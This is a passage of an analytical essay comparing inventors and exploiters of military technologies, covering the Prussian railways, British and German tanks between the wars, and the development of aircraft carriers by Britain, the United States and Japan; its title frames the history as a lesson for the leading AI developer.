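# Inventors and exploiters of new military technologies, and what the record implies for the leading AI developer

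## What does it mean to invent a weapon, and what does it mean to exploit it?

The state that first builds a new weapon is sometimes not the one that wins with it, as two well-known British cases show. Britain built the first tanks and sent them into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916. But most people associate tanks with the German army, which used them in 1940 to lead an attack that defeated France in six weeks. Britain also pioneered the aircraft carrier, and its navy launched an air raid from ships in 1914, years before any other navy had working carriers. When carriers first decided a naval war, in the Pacific in 1942, the fleets were Japanese and American.

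Hundley (1999) drew a general rule from such cases in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA: when a new technology transforms warfare, the first country to exploit it fully is often not the one that invented it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied this rule to artificial intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he warned that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the carrier. Both arguments depend on where one draws the line between inventing and exploiting a technology, and the literature doesn't draw it as carefully as it should.

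### Four terms

Invention means making the first working version of a weapon or technique, wherever that happens. First fielding means the first issue of that weapon to military units in usable numbers. Exploitation means using it, with suitable organisation and doctrine (the agreed way of fighting that a military teaches and trains), so as to change the outcome of campaigns or the balance of power. Military innovation is a significant change in how a military organises itself and fights. Horowitz distinguishes it from technological innovation because it need not involve new technology. The Royal Navy at first saw the carrier as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The Americans and the Japanese treated it as a mobile airfield, which Horowitz counts as the military innovation.

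Any of the four can occur without the others. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force. Test guns fired projectiles at hypersonic speeds, but the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that the Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 without issuing any guns to the fleet.

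It is more common to field a weapon without exploiting it. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly five hundred British tanks broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich points out in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994) that the British had made no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough. Innovation can also happen without a new weapon. Mass conscription in revolutionary France changed the scale of land warfare, and it depended on a political upheaval.

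It can be hard even to say who invented a weapon. Hundley's first example of an inventor who missed the benefit is the machine gun. He says its key inventors were Americans, yet European armies first used it decisively, in Africa, while George Custer left his four Gatling guns in garrison before the Little Bighorn in 1876 because he saw no tactical value in them. But Hiram Maxim, the American who built the first fully automatic machine gun, did the work in London. If we credit an invention to the country where it was made, Britain invented the Maxim gun and its army used it to great effect, which makes the gun a counterexample.

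### Prussia's railways, rifles and telegraph

Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71 show clearly that the four terms describe different things, because the materials were not secret. By 1860 any large European state could have railways, rifled firearms and the electric telegraph. Railways came from British civil engineering, and British and American inventors had developed the telegraph. Prussia had one invention of its own, the needle-gun, a breech-loading rifle designed by the gunsmith Johann Nikolaus Dreyse that a soldier could reload lying down. The Prussian army began to issue it in the 1840s.

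Prussia was also not the first to take railways to war. Hundley credits France, which moved 250,000 men to northern Italy in 1859 faster than any army had moved before. Both sides in the American Civil War then ran whole campaigns by rail and telegraph. But Krepinevich notes that both sides took years to see how thoroughly rifled weapons had overturned Napoleonic tactics, and that generals who clung to those tactics exposed their men to slaughter at Fredericksburg and Gettysburg.

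In 1860 Prussia lacked a way of fighting to match its equipment. An account on the history site Weapons and Warfare traces the change that followed to Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, who developed new strategic and operational concepts, and Albrecht von Roon, the war minister, who altered the army's institutions to get the most out of them. Moltke's staff planned railway movements in peacetime, sent the armies forward on separate lines, directed them by telegraph, and aimed to bring them together on the battlefield. Roon enlarged the regular army and its yearly intake of conscripts. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and then, with its German allies, beat France.

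The British invented the railway, the French were the first to make large military use of it, and the Prussians developed the military innovation in the 1860s and exploited it in 1866 and 1870. Showalter (2001), in *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871*, notes that American analysts define a revolution in military affairs (RMA) as an asymmetry between the two sides in technology and organisation. In the war against France, the asymmetry in infantry weapons favoured the loser, since the French Chassepot rifle far outranged the Prussian needle-gun. The Prussians did have better artillery, so their victory was not purely the result of staff work. Still, *Inventing the Railroad and Rifle Revolution* (2007) concludes that, in the period as a whole, states had to find new ways of thinking, organising and linking technologies together before they could adapt successfully to the industrial age.

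Prussia invented the needle-gun, fielded it first and won with it against Austria, so this case also doesn't fit the simple story in which one country invents a weapon and another profits from it. Whether Prussia counts as an inventor or a follower (a state that adopts a weapon after another has invented or fielded it) depends on which piece of its equipment one considers.

### Krepinevich's four elements

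Krepinevich's 1994 essay gives the best-known general account of how new technology leads to military victory. He counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, defining one as a change that fundamentally alters how wars are fought and dramatically raises the effectiveness of armed forces, often tenfold or more. He argues that a revolution requires all four of the following elements: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation.

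His own history of siege artillery shows how the elements build on one another. Roger Bacon wrote down a recipe for gunpowder in 1267, and cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later, but for almost a century after that besieged towns still surrendered mainly because they ran out of supplies. The technology then improved, with cheaper iron for gun barrels and better powder. Founders used these advances to make longer-barrelled guns that shot further and more accurately, which is systems development. The operational innovation came when commanders learned to batter down a town's walls instead of starving it out. Finally, armies formed artillery siege trains, standing organisations that could do this repeatedly. From the 1420s the number of towns that surrendered to gunfire rose sharply.

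Krepinevich's most important inference is that the last two elements, the new way of fighting and the new organisation, usually separated winners from losers. He bases this on the fact that all the major military organisations in the cases he surveys got the new technology fairly quickly. If he is right, invention by itself confers rather little advantage. But the inference depends heavily on quick access, which is least likely when a technology is hard to copy. He treats nuclear weapons as a revolution so radical that nearly everyone recognised it at once, and for most states the obstacle was getting the bomb.

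Other writers give much the same list. FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994), two American naval officers, list three preconditions, and Hundley lists three components: technology, doctrine and organisation. Lawrence (2025) rejects the term "revolution" and says he has always believed in an evolution in military affairs. Krepinevich had anticipated this objection. He wrote that water cools gradually but still turns to ice at a particular temperature. In the same way, armies come to recognise, over a fairly short period, that accumulated changes have made their old ideas useless.

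A harder problem is that the scheme explains defeats more easily than it predicts them. FitzSimonds and van Tol concede that people generally recognise a revolution only afterwards, and they doubt that many observers in 1939 would have guessed how inferior the British and French forces were. Once a country has lost, an analyst can nearly always find an element that it lacked. The four elements are therefore informative only if analysts look for them in prewar evidence, such as manuals, exercises, budgets and unit structures.

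### How Britain became the warning

In the early 1990s, American analysts treated the British failures as a lesson for their own country, which had just won. The story starts with Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compared American military power with that of rivals. In the foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Marshall recalls that in the 1970s his office noticed Soviet officers writing about a coming upheaval in warfare. The United States was building the sensors and precision weapons that would bring it about, but Soviet theorists were thinking more about what it meant, which could worry anyone who knew the history of the tank.

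Krepinevich, then Marshall's military assistant, wrote an assessment at Marshall's request and circulated it in July 1992. It compared the Gulf War of 1991 with Cambrai, as a glimpse of what new weapons might do, and suggested that the present revolution might be at a stage like "the early 1920s". That put the United States in the position Britain had held then. Krepinevich cautioned that the British army had the machines, theorists such as J. F. C. Fuller and every reason to avoid another trench war, but still could not make the organisational change. He also gave other causes for the failure, among them Britain's wish to keep its army off the Continent. The 1994 essay reduces this caution to one sentence, that Britain held a dominant position in mechanised and carrier warfare and "quickly forfeited" it.

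Marshall gave the same lesson in a memo of May 1994, reprinted as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011). He wrote that the countries that did well in the first years of the Second World War had worked on concepts, organisation, training and doctrine beforehand, and that the United States had to lead in this even more than in technology. FitzSimonds and van Tol, who worked in his office, pointed out that Japan had been more than a match for American forces early in the Pacific war, with an economy perhaps 15 per cent the size of America's. They were answering the objection that nobody could afford to match American forces. Even Donnelly's *No end of a lesson*, a reply arguing against Krepinevich in the same issue of The National Interest, also likened the American dilemma to that of the British army in the early 1920s.

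Marshall says the office studied the 1920s and 1930s because the scale of change seemed comparable and American military institutions still resembled those of that time. These are sensible reasons to look there for advice on reform, but not a basis for estimating how often inventors lose. Marshall, Krepinevich, FitzSimonds and van Tol also all worked in one office, so their agreement counts for less than four independent opinions would. The historian Williamson Murray has suggested that the years from 1872 to 1914 may hold more relevant lessons.

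### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

People who say that inventors lose their advantage may mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The weak version of the claim is that invention does not guarantee advantage. One clear case, such as Cambrai or the French railways of 1859, is enough to establish this. I know of no serious writer who denies it, though governments that count patents and prototypes may overlook it.

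The middle version is that rivals often overtake the inventor. Hundley asserts this, and Krepinevich lists examples: the French led in early submarines, but Germany used them to devastating effect; the Americans led in early aviation but had fallen behind several European states by 1917; and Soviet engineers adapted an American tank design of the 1920s on the way to the T-34. The list can't show how often this happens, because it omits inventors who exploited their own weapons, such as the English, who developed the longbow in their own wars and then used it to destroy a French army at Crécy in 1346. The rival that overtakes the inventor is also not always a weaker challenger. France pioneered steam warships and seagoing ironclads in the 1840s and 1850s, but Britain's navy, the richest and strongest in the world, caught up and passed it.

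The strong version holds that being first is itself a handicap, so the inventor would have done better if somebody else had gone first. Its defenders can point to some plausible mechanisms. Krepinevich observed in 1992 that the Treaty of Versailles had taken away Germany's tanks and aircraft, so the German army had no large stock of old equipment to constrain its choices. Horowitz argues that reformers struggle to make the case for change in a military that believes it already leads.

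Both of these, however, are disadvantages of being the incumbent, the power that leads under the existing way of fighting. Britain in 1918 was both an incumbent and an inventor, so its example makes the two hard to tell apart. Its admirals would have been just as attached to their battleships if another navy had built the first carrier. Hundley separately finds that dominant powers rarely bring about military revolutions, though he allows the US Navy's carriers as an exception. That finding also concerns incumbents, and one could accept it in full while rejecting the strong version.

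Evidence for the strong version would have to show that the invention itself caused the harm, perhaps by tying an army to an immature design or by alerting an enemy too early. Winston Churchill, who had backed the tank from the start, complained that the army revealed it to the Germans too early by using only a few dozen at the Somme.

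## Why did Germany, and not Britain, break through with tanks in 1940?

The early disclosure of the tank on the Somme, which Churchill complained about, explains very little of Germany's success in 1940. The German army was reluctant about tanks throughout the First World War and built only about twenty of its own before the armistice. Britain kept its lead for more than a decade after 1916, and most of the German work behind the victories of 1940 dates from after 1925. It is harder to explain how the British army lost its lead to an army that could not legally own tanks.

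### The British lead, 1916 to 1928

The first tank attack went badly. Thirty-two tanks took part, and only nine reached the German lines, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Fourteen months later, at Cambrai, several hundred tanks attacking together were more effective. By the end of the war the British Tank Corps had grown to twenty battalions, and the army had learned to break into defended positions by combining tanks with infantry, aircraft and a carefully timed artillery barrage.

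Fuller, the Tank Corps' leading staff officer, wanted to go much further. Under his "Plan 1919", heavy tanks would open gaps in the German line, and fast medium tanks would then drive through and attack the enemy's headquarters. He reasoned that an army without its commanders would collapse, so the attackers would not have to destroy its fighting units one by one. The plan depended on a new tank, the Medium D, which could in theory reach twenty miles an hour but was still full of faults when the war ended.

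Britain led in peacetime experiments too. In 1926 Sir George Milne, the head of the army, agreed to set up an Experimental Mechanized Force, and in 1927 it became the world's first fully mechanised combat brigade. It had light tanks for reconnaissance, a battalion of medium tanks for the assault, a machine-gun battalion, five batteries of motorised or mechanised artillery and a company of engineers in vehicles. In composition it roughly resembled what the Germans would build eight years later, but its wheeled and tracked vehicles could stay together only at very low speed.

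The exercises also disappointed. In 1927 the force had to seize some high ground, but the opposing infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The following year the same division, with some tanks and guns added, held the force to a stalemate. *Dangerous Changes* (Kuo, 2022), a study of British and German armour, notes that the director of the 1928 exercises had planned them to expose the force's limitations. The War Office dissolved the force that year.

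### What slowed the British down

The simplest part of the answer is that Britain spent little on its army. In August 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and from 1928 the government renewed that assumption daily. The Treasury pushed defence spending down to about a fifth below its prewar level in real terms, and the army fared worst of the services. Its budget fell by a quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26 and reached its lowest point in 1932. A single experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's annual budget for tank experiments. Even after the cabinet dropped the ten-year assumption in 1932, most of the new money went to the air force and the navy.

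The same army had to garrison an empire that covered a quarter of the world's land, contain an insurgency in Ireland and, under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, help guarantee the borders between Germany, France and Belgium. It had 3.5 million men at the armistice and 350,000 two years later. Sir Henry Wilson, then its professional head, complained in 1920 that it was "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". Units at home regularly changed places with units in India and the Middle East, so the War Office could not mechanise a battalion in England without considering how it would cope as a colonial police force.

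British officers also disagreed about what tanks were for. Infantry commanders wanted heavily armoured tanks that would advance with their men at walking pace. The cavalry and much of the Royal Tank Corps wanted fast, thinly armoured tanks for reconnaissance and raiding. British factories built both kinds, and most of these tanks carried a two-pounder gun that could pierce armour but had no high-explosive shell to suppress infantry or anti-tank guns.

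Another quarrel, within the tank force itself, did more damage. Colonel Percy Hobart wanted an independent brigade almost entirely of tanks. George Lindsay, who had earlier favoured something similar, now wanted a mechanised division that included infantry and artillery. In 1934 Lindsay commanded a temporary division in a trial exercise. It had three days to break through and wreck the enemy's supply and command centres, but the opposing infantry division won by blocking its retreat with mines, anti-tank guns and motorised troops. Accounts of the exercise attribute the defeat to poor training, clashing personalities and umpires who restricted what Lindsay could do. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay, and Hobart's all-tank brigade became the model. The armoured division that followed in the late 1930s entered the war with one infantry battalion, while later wartime divisions had four.

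### How Germany built the panzer division

The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany tanks, aircraft and heavy artillery and limited its army to 100,000 men. The army began by writing down what it had learned in the war. Its 1921 regulation on combined-arms fighting kept the infiltration tactics of 1917–18, in which assault troops slipped past strongpoints and left them for others to deal with. The regulation also covered close air support and tanks, neither of which the army had, and assumed that infantry, guns and engineers would work together in units of a battalion or smaller. German officers also learned to command from near the front and to act on a superior's intention without waiting for detailed orders, which suited fast operations.

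In the mid-1920s the German army's transport department began secretly studying tanks. Its officers used dummy tanks on manoeuvres and tested prototypes at a hidden school in the Soviet Union. But the most important lessons came from foreign books and journals, according to the military historian Pöhlmann, in *Hitler's Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*. By 1928, he argues, Guderian and the other specialists had learned enough to start fitting tanks into the army's doctrine.

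The Germans next had to decide how large a tank formation should be. Most armies that had experimented with armour had stopped at the brigade. The Germans debated the question between 1929 and 1934 and chose the division, which was big enough to include everything tanks needed to keep moving. Guderian had decided by 1929 that developing tanks alone was useless, because infantry, artillery, engineers and supply troops had to move at the same speed in the same formation. In 1931 he took over a motor transport battalion and tested the idea on a small scale, with one company each of motorcycles, armoured cars, anti-tank guns and dummy tanks.

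Guderian differed most sharply from the British tank enthusiasts over anti-tank guns. They saw the guns as a threat to tanks and trusted speed to overcome it, while he made the guns part of his own force. If German tanks met enemy tanks, they could fall back and lure the enemy onto a line of hidden guns.

The German formation relied on radio to stay coordinated. Guderian had worked with radio sets in 1914 and wanted one in every armoured vehicle. *Radio to Free Europe* (Clark, 1998), a thesis on tank communications, describes the resulting system, in which platoon commanders had two-way sets and the tanks under them had receivers, so an officer could redirect moving vehicles by voice. Britain had done good early work on tank radio, and in the early 1930s Colonel Charles Broad of the Royal Tank Corps pushed through sets with preset frequencies that held steady in a moving tank. But the sets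 were expensive and reached individual tanks very slowly, and the British force that landed in France in 1939 had a communications system suited to infantry.

Money and factories came last. The German army started secret rearmament programmes in 1927 and 1932, and after 1933 Hitler put rearmament ahead of every other task. Mass production of tanks began in the spring of 1934. The army set up a test division that winter, tried it out in a manoeuvre in August 1935, and formed three panzer divisions on 15 October. Each had nearly 12,000 men, organised into a tank brigade, a motorised rifle brigade, a motorised artillery regiment, and battalions for reconnaissance, anti-tank defence and engineering.

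These divisions still had a lot to learn. The Spanish Civil War exposed the thin armour and weak guns of the early German tanks. Weapons and Warfare notes that even after the panzer divisions got their own manual in June 1938, tank regiments led and motorised infantry followed in support, and that closely mixed battle groups came only later in the war. Guderian did not create the divisions alone. He later described their creation as his own fight against a conservative high command, but Pöhlmann points out that this version rests mainly on Guderian's memoirs. Pöhlmann gives much of the credit to Guderian's superior, Oswald Lutz, and some to Ludwig Beck, the chief of the general staff, whom Guderian cast as his chief opponent.

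### The tanks of May 1940

Germany did not win by having more tanks. The counts below come from the history blog Chris Intel Corner (2013), which takes its Allied figures from Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), an edition of the official German history of the campaign.

| Force | Tanks | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,582 | 554 Panzer I, 920 Panzer II, 349 Panzer III, 280 Panzer IV, 325 Czech-built, 154 command tanks |
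| France | 3,254 | north-eastern front only |
| Britain | 640 | 310 with the army in France, 330 on the way |
| Belgium | about 270 | |
| Netherlands | 40 | armoured vehicles of all kinds |

The Allies therefore had about 1.6 tanks for every German one. Other counts differ a little. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* gives about 2,400 for Germany, which is close to the blog's total without the command tanks. More than half of the German tanks were Panzer I and II, light tanks armed with nothing heavier than machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. The British Matilda II had armour so thick that, according to Weapons and Warfare, German anti-tank guns could hardly penetrate it.

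German tanks were better in ways that comparisons of armour and guns leave out. Armorama's review of *German Tanks in France 1940* highlights the three-man turret of the better German models. A French commander had to aim, load and fire the gun himself, and while doing so he lost control of his tank and the fight around it. France's most common tank, the Renault R35, had a crew of two. French tanks were also short of radios.

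The largest difference was in organisation. Germany put its tanks into ten panzer divisions and sent seven of them through the hilly Ardennes towards one stretch of the river Meuse. The Allies spread many of theirs along the front to support infantry. France had a few mechanised divisions, and a few heavy armoured ones that it had started to form only in the winter of 1939–40. The British force in France had no armoured division when the Germans attacked. The 1st Armoured Division crossed from Britain during the battle and lost its strength piecemeal.

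At Sedan on 13 May, riflemen and engineers paddled over the Meuse in rubber boats under cover of a day-long air attack, and the tanks crossed only after engineers had built a bridge. An all-tank brigade of the kind Hobart wanted would have had no way to cross. Once over the river, Guderian's corps broke out and drove for the Channel coast, which cut off the best Allied forces in Belgium.

German losses were heavy even so. The campaign cost Germany 839 tanks, about a third of the number it started with.

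### How much did the Germans take from Fuller and Liddell Hart?

For decades most readers believed that the Germans got their ideas about tank warfare from Britain. If they did, British theorists invented the method as well as the tank, and the case that inventors lose out is stronger. The belief came mainly from Basil Liddell Hart, a retired British captain and military journalist who had written about armoured warfare since the 1920s. After 1945 he interviewed captured German generals and campaigned on behalf of some of them. Their tributes to his influence then appeared in his books and theirs.

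The political scientist John Mearsheimer discredited this story in a 1988 book, showing that Liddell Hart had solicited praise from the generals, sometimes supplied the wording, and then quoted it as independent testimony. The English edition of Guderian's memoirs has a paragraph crediting Liddell Hart that the German original lacks. The generals also had good reason to please him, since some of them faced possible trial for war crimes when he first met them. James Corum, a historian of the German army, went further and traced German armoured thinking to Hans von Seeckt's army after the First World War, which had its own writers on tanks by 1923.

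Gat disagreed in *British Armour Theory and the Rise of the Panzer Arm* (2000). He went to the interwar German records, which Liddell Hart could not have doctored, and concluded that British theory and practice had decisively influenced the men who created the panzer divisions. The records do show that the Germans paid close attention to the British. The German army compiled a 32-page report on the British tank manoeuvres of 1932. In 1935, long before anyone had a reason to flatter Fuller or Liddell Hart, Walther Nehring, an officer who worked with Guderian, praised them in print as the men behind British progress. Gat also thinks Corum blurs an important difference, because the German writings of the early 1920s treated tanks along conventional lines.

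The evidence suggests that British ideas had a fairly large influence on the Germans in the late 1920s and early 1930s, but that Liddell Hart personally had less influence than he claimed. German authors who discussed the British school usually cited Fuller. The Germans adopted the British idea that tanks could strike deep into the enemy's rear, but rejected the all-tank formation that Fuller and Hobart wanted to use.

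### Did Britain innovate too much?

Kuo argues that every interwar head of the British army accepted mechanisation, and that the army adopted a radical theory of armoured war before it had good evidence that the theory worked. This is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation for British failure, which Liddell Hart also did much to spread, that cavalrymen and conservative generals stifled the tank pioneers.

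Kuo's explanation starts with the British army's growing commitments and shrinking resources. Officers who doubted that the army could carry out its missions were ready to gamble. Fuller and Liddell Hart offered them a small, cheap all-tank force that would beat larger armies in Europe, police the empire and need fewer soldiers. According to Kuo, enthusiasts repeatedly explained away evidence against the idea. When exercises went badly, they blamed the equipment, the umpires or the commander. When critics warned about anti-tank guns, Liddell Hart replied that real guns were expensive and that fast tanks would go round them. Meanwhile the army let its skill at combining infantry, tanks and artillery decline, though that skill had won the battles of 1918. Germany had a smaller gap between its commitments and its resources, a single main mission and a clear expectation of rearming, so it could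 add tanks to its older methods gradually.

Kuo tests his theory on the war in the Libyan and Egyptian desert from February 1941 to November 1942. He leaves out the Battle of France because British armour played only a limited and late part in it, which means his theory cannot by itself account for the defeat of 1940. The desert is a good test because Britain should have won there. Britain began almost every battle with more tanks, guns and infantry, the open ground suited the all-tank theory, and Hobart himself had trained one of the British divisions.

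Britain lost repeatedly in North Africa. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded at the end of the year, but with very heavy tank losses, and by June 1942 Erwin Rommel had beaten the British at Gazala and taken the town. British tanks typically charged without infantry or artillery support. Rommel met them with anti-tank guns and saved his own tanks for attacking supply columns, infantry and headquarters. British infantry had come to rely on tanks for protection, so generals had to scatter their armour to reassure them.

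Kuo's best evidence is that the British army recovered by dropping much of its innovation. In July 1942, at the first battle of El Alamein, and again at Alam Halfa around the start of September, the British stopped Rommel by coordinating tanks, artillery and anti-tank guns. Bernard Montgomery then spent almost two months retraining the army in methods close to those of 1918, with rehearsed infantry assaults behind a creeping barrage. In the second battle of El Alamein, which lasted twelve days, his army suffered 13,110 casualties, almost exactly the number he had told his medical services to expect.

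Other things also changed in 1942. The British had new American Sherman tanks, better anti-tank guns and growing control of the air, while Rommel was short of fuel and far from his ports. Kuo can answer that Britain lost in 1941 despite a large material advantage, but this doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from the change of method. He also tests his theory directly only once, since he treats Germany as a comparison and does not claim that the theory predicted German success.

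Kuo and Clark also disagree about the facts. Kuo describes an army that embraced armoured doctrine, while Clark describes one that rejected it. Both descriptions fit part of the army. The Royal Tank Corps and the armoured divisions that grew out of it accepted the all-tank theory, but the force that went to France in 1939 was an infantry army. British tanks and infantry prepared for different kinds of war and did not learn to fight together. Kuo's most useful finding for the wider question of inventors and exploiters is that an inventor can lose its lead by energetically developing its own weapon in the wrong direction. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, draws the related lesson that a preoccupation with novelty leads people to neglect older skills.

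### Was the victory of 1940 a matter of luck?

The German campaign could easily have gone differently. The first German plan put the main effort in Belgium, where the Allies expected it, and Hitler adopted the Ardennes plan only in February 1940. Frieser argues that the German victory was not inevitable and that both sides had solid military systems and sound campaign plans. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Blitzkrieg* by the British historian Lloyd Clark, he identifies several moments when the French could have disrupted or even stopped the advance if they had concentrated their tanks. In the US Army study *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, Richardson denies that the campaign was a major breakthrough in directing large operations.

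Others think this gives chance too much credit. The Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* replies to Frieser that German tanks had radios because Guderian ordered them, and that armies make their own luck. That helps explain why the Germans could use an opening when they found one, but it doesn't show that they were bound to find one. Guderian disobeyed his superiors so openly during his drive to the coast that they briefly relieved him of command, and a well-timed French counterattack would have made the drive a blunder.

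German preparation made a breakthrough possible in 1940, but it was French and British mistakes that made it complete. The campaign alone can't establish that German organisation was better, because Germany could have won by luck. The same difference between German and British methods appeared again in Libya, in battles that Rommel fought against superior numbers, which strengthens the case.

### How quickly others caught up

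Competent followers with factories needed two or three years to catch up with Germany, and they suffered serious defeats along the way. The Red Army lost enormous forces in 1941 and learned from the Germans who destroyed them. It already had tanks, the medium T-34 and the heavy KV-1, that many German guns could not stop. By July 1943, about two years after the invasion, it had also improved its combined-arms methods, and it halted the German attack at Kursk. Britain took about two and a half years, from the fall of France to the second battle of El Alamein. The United States formed its Armored Force in 1940, and its troops landed in North Africa in November 1942 with FM radios that were clearer than the German sets. They were still badly beaten at Kasserine Pass three months later.

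The panzer divisions decided the campaign of 1940 but not the war. Britain had the Channel and the Soviet Union had hundreds of miles of territory behind its front, which gave both countries time to copy and adapt. France had neither, and its army could not return to the field that summer, whatever it learned from the defeat. After Kursk, Pöhlmann writes, German tanks had to give up their independent role and guard the infantry, which was roughly the job the British had given the first tanks in 1916.

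## Why did Japan and the United States overtake Britain in aircraft carriers?

Japan and the United States overtook Britain in aircraft carriers after learning much about them from the British. As with tanks, Britain invented the carrier but had little money and a muddled organisation. The United States, however, was the richest country in the world, so a challenger's drive to catch up can't be the whole explanation.

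### The British lead

An American civilian pilot, Eugene Ely, made the first take-off from a ship in November 1910. Two months later he landed on another, the cruiser Pennsylvania, where weighted ropes laid across a platform caught his aircraft. The US Navy did not then build a carrier, but the Royal Navy, which was at war, commissioned HMS Furious, a battlecruiser with a flight deck over part of her hull, in 1917.

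On 19 July 1918 seven Sopwith Camel fighters flew from Furious to the German airship base at Tondern and destroyed two airships. One pilot drowned, and three came down in neutral Denmark, which interned them. None landed back on the ship, because her bridge and funnel made landing too dangerous. HMS Argus, which entered service later that year, was the first carrier with a single full-length flight deck.

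Neither the Americans nor the Japanese had any experience of operating carriers when the naval powers signed the Washington Treaty on arms limitation in February 1922, according to Wildenberg's *Midway* (2004). Both started from British work. The first American carrier, the converted coal ship Langley, vaguely resembled the British carrier Argus and, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, made no major technical improvement on British designs. Japan designed its first carrier, Hosho, largely with British help, and an unofficial British mission began training its naval airmen in 1921.

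### Two masters for one air arm

The Admiralty kept its carriers after the war but lost control of the aircraft that flew from them. On 1 April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service with the army's to form the Royal Air Force (RAF). Under a 1924 agreement, the two services shared what became known as the Fleet Air Arm. The Air Ministry supplied the aircraft, while the Admiralty specified the types and numbers and paid for them. More than half the pilots were naval officers, but they held RAF rank. The crews came under naval discipline at sea and RAF authority ashore.

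In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997), the American naval officer van Tol argues that this arrangement ended the British idea of the carrier as a striking weapon. The officers who had experimented with air strikes during the war moved together to the RAF, where promotion went to believers in strategic bombing. Those who stayed in the navy liked aircraft, but still saw them as scouts and spotters for the battleships. Ambitious naval officers had better routes to promotion than flying. *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (1994) adds that no naval officer commanded even a flight of the Fleet Air Arm until 1927, and that many of the navy's experienced airmen were observers rather than pilots.

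The arrangement also affected the carriers' aircraft. Van Tol describes aircraft buying as a zero-sum contest in which the RAF consistently opposed larger air groups for carriers. The Admiralty shares the blame because it chose the aircraft types. The navy had so little expertise in aviation that it submitted no advanced designs, and its crews went to war in the Swordfish, a biplane torpedo bomber.

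In July 1937 the government decided to return the Fleet Air Arm to the navy. By May 1938 the first group of short-service officers for the new Air Branch had only begun their training (Hansard, 1938). The Admiralty took administrative control on 24 May 1939, little more than three months before the war.

### Landing, parking and launching

A carrier's value depended on how many aircraft it could launch and recover, and in the early 1920s that number was very small. Under the British method, which the Americans and Japanese copied, each pilot landed on an empty deck, and the crew took the aircraft down to the hangar by lift before the next pilot landed. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2024) puts the time for each landing and clearing of the deck at about five minutes in the mid-1920s.

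If returning pilots have enough fuel to circle for half an hour and each landing takes five minutes, only six or seven can land before the rest run out of fuel. The captain therefore must not send up more than that, however many aircraft the hangar holds. Launching was slow too. The crew of HMS Eagle, which had flying trials in 1920, took so long to position aircraft between take-offs that the ship could keep only six in the air at a time.

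Arresting wires and crash barriers removed this limit. Wires across the rear of the deck caught a hook on the aircraft and stopped it in a short distance. Further forward, the crew raised a collapsible barrier of heavy wire netting. They lowered it to let each stopped aircraft taxi forward, then raised it again. The next pilot could land about thirty seconds after the last, so sixty aircraft could land in half an hour, compared with six or seven before. The landed aircraft stayed on the forward deck, in a "deck park", until the crew moved them to the rear for the next launch.

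The deck park also raised the number of aircraft a ship could carry. Hangar size set the limit on British and Japanese carriers, while the Americans used the hangar mainly for repairs and filled the flight deck with aircraft. This was more dangerous, because a pilot who missed the wires hit the barrier, whereas on a clear deck he could open his throttle and go round again. Langley's airmen protested when their commander introduced the system, and Naval Gazing doubts that any British captain could have demanded the same of his pilots.

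The number of aircraft mattered so much because carriers could do great damage but were easily disabled. A few bombs through the flight deck could put a carrier out of action even if it stayed afloat, and before radar its crew had almost no way to detect a raid in time. The side that struck first therefore had the advantage, provided it sent enough aircraft for some to get through.

The table compares three carriers of about 1940. The American and Japanese figures are Wildenberg's standard air groups. The British carrier is HMS Illustrious, which had hangar space for 36 aircraft and sent 21 Swordfish against the Italian fleet at Taranto in November 1940, in waves of twelve and nine. Japanese carriers usually launched one attack squadron at a time with a fighter escort. American carriers had to launch the whole strike at once because the parked aircraft filled the deck.

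| | HMS Illustrious | Japanese carrier | American carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft aboard | 36 | 63 | 72 |
| Bombers and torpedo aircraft | 21 | 42 | 54 |
| Attackers in the first launch | 12 | 21 | 54 |
| Expected hits without opposition | 2.4 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Expected hits if defenders stop ten attackers | 0.4 | 2.2 | 8.8 |

The last two rows use a hit rate of one in five attackers, about what American dive-bombers managed in prewar exercises against manoeuvring ships. That rate and the ten aircraft stopped by the defenders are both assumptions, and torpedo aircraft would have had a different hit rate. Even so, a modest difference in ships could become a large difference in battle. The American carrier has twice as many aircraft as the British one but scores 22 times as many hits in the last row, because the defenders stop most of a small strike and only a fraction of a large one.

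The British fleet as a whole was also short of aircraft. Naval Encyclopedia's *FAA & Coastal Command (1919-1945)* puts the Fleet Air Arm's front-line strength at 232 aircraft in September 1939, not enough to equip four Japanese carriers.

### How the Americans worked it out

The American navy first learned the importance of aircraft numbers from war games of carrier battles, which officers played at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in the early 1920s. Admiral William Sims, the college's president, insisted on basing the rules on real data, and his staff wrote regularly to aviators to get it. The games suggested that a carrier's striking power comes in pulses, that the number of aircraft in the air matters most, and that the enemy's carriers should be the first target.

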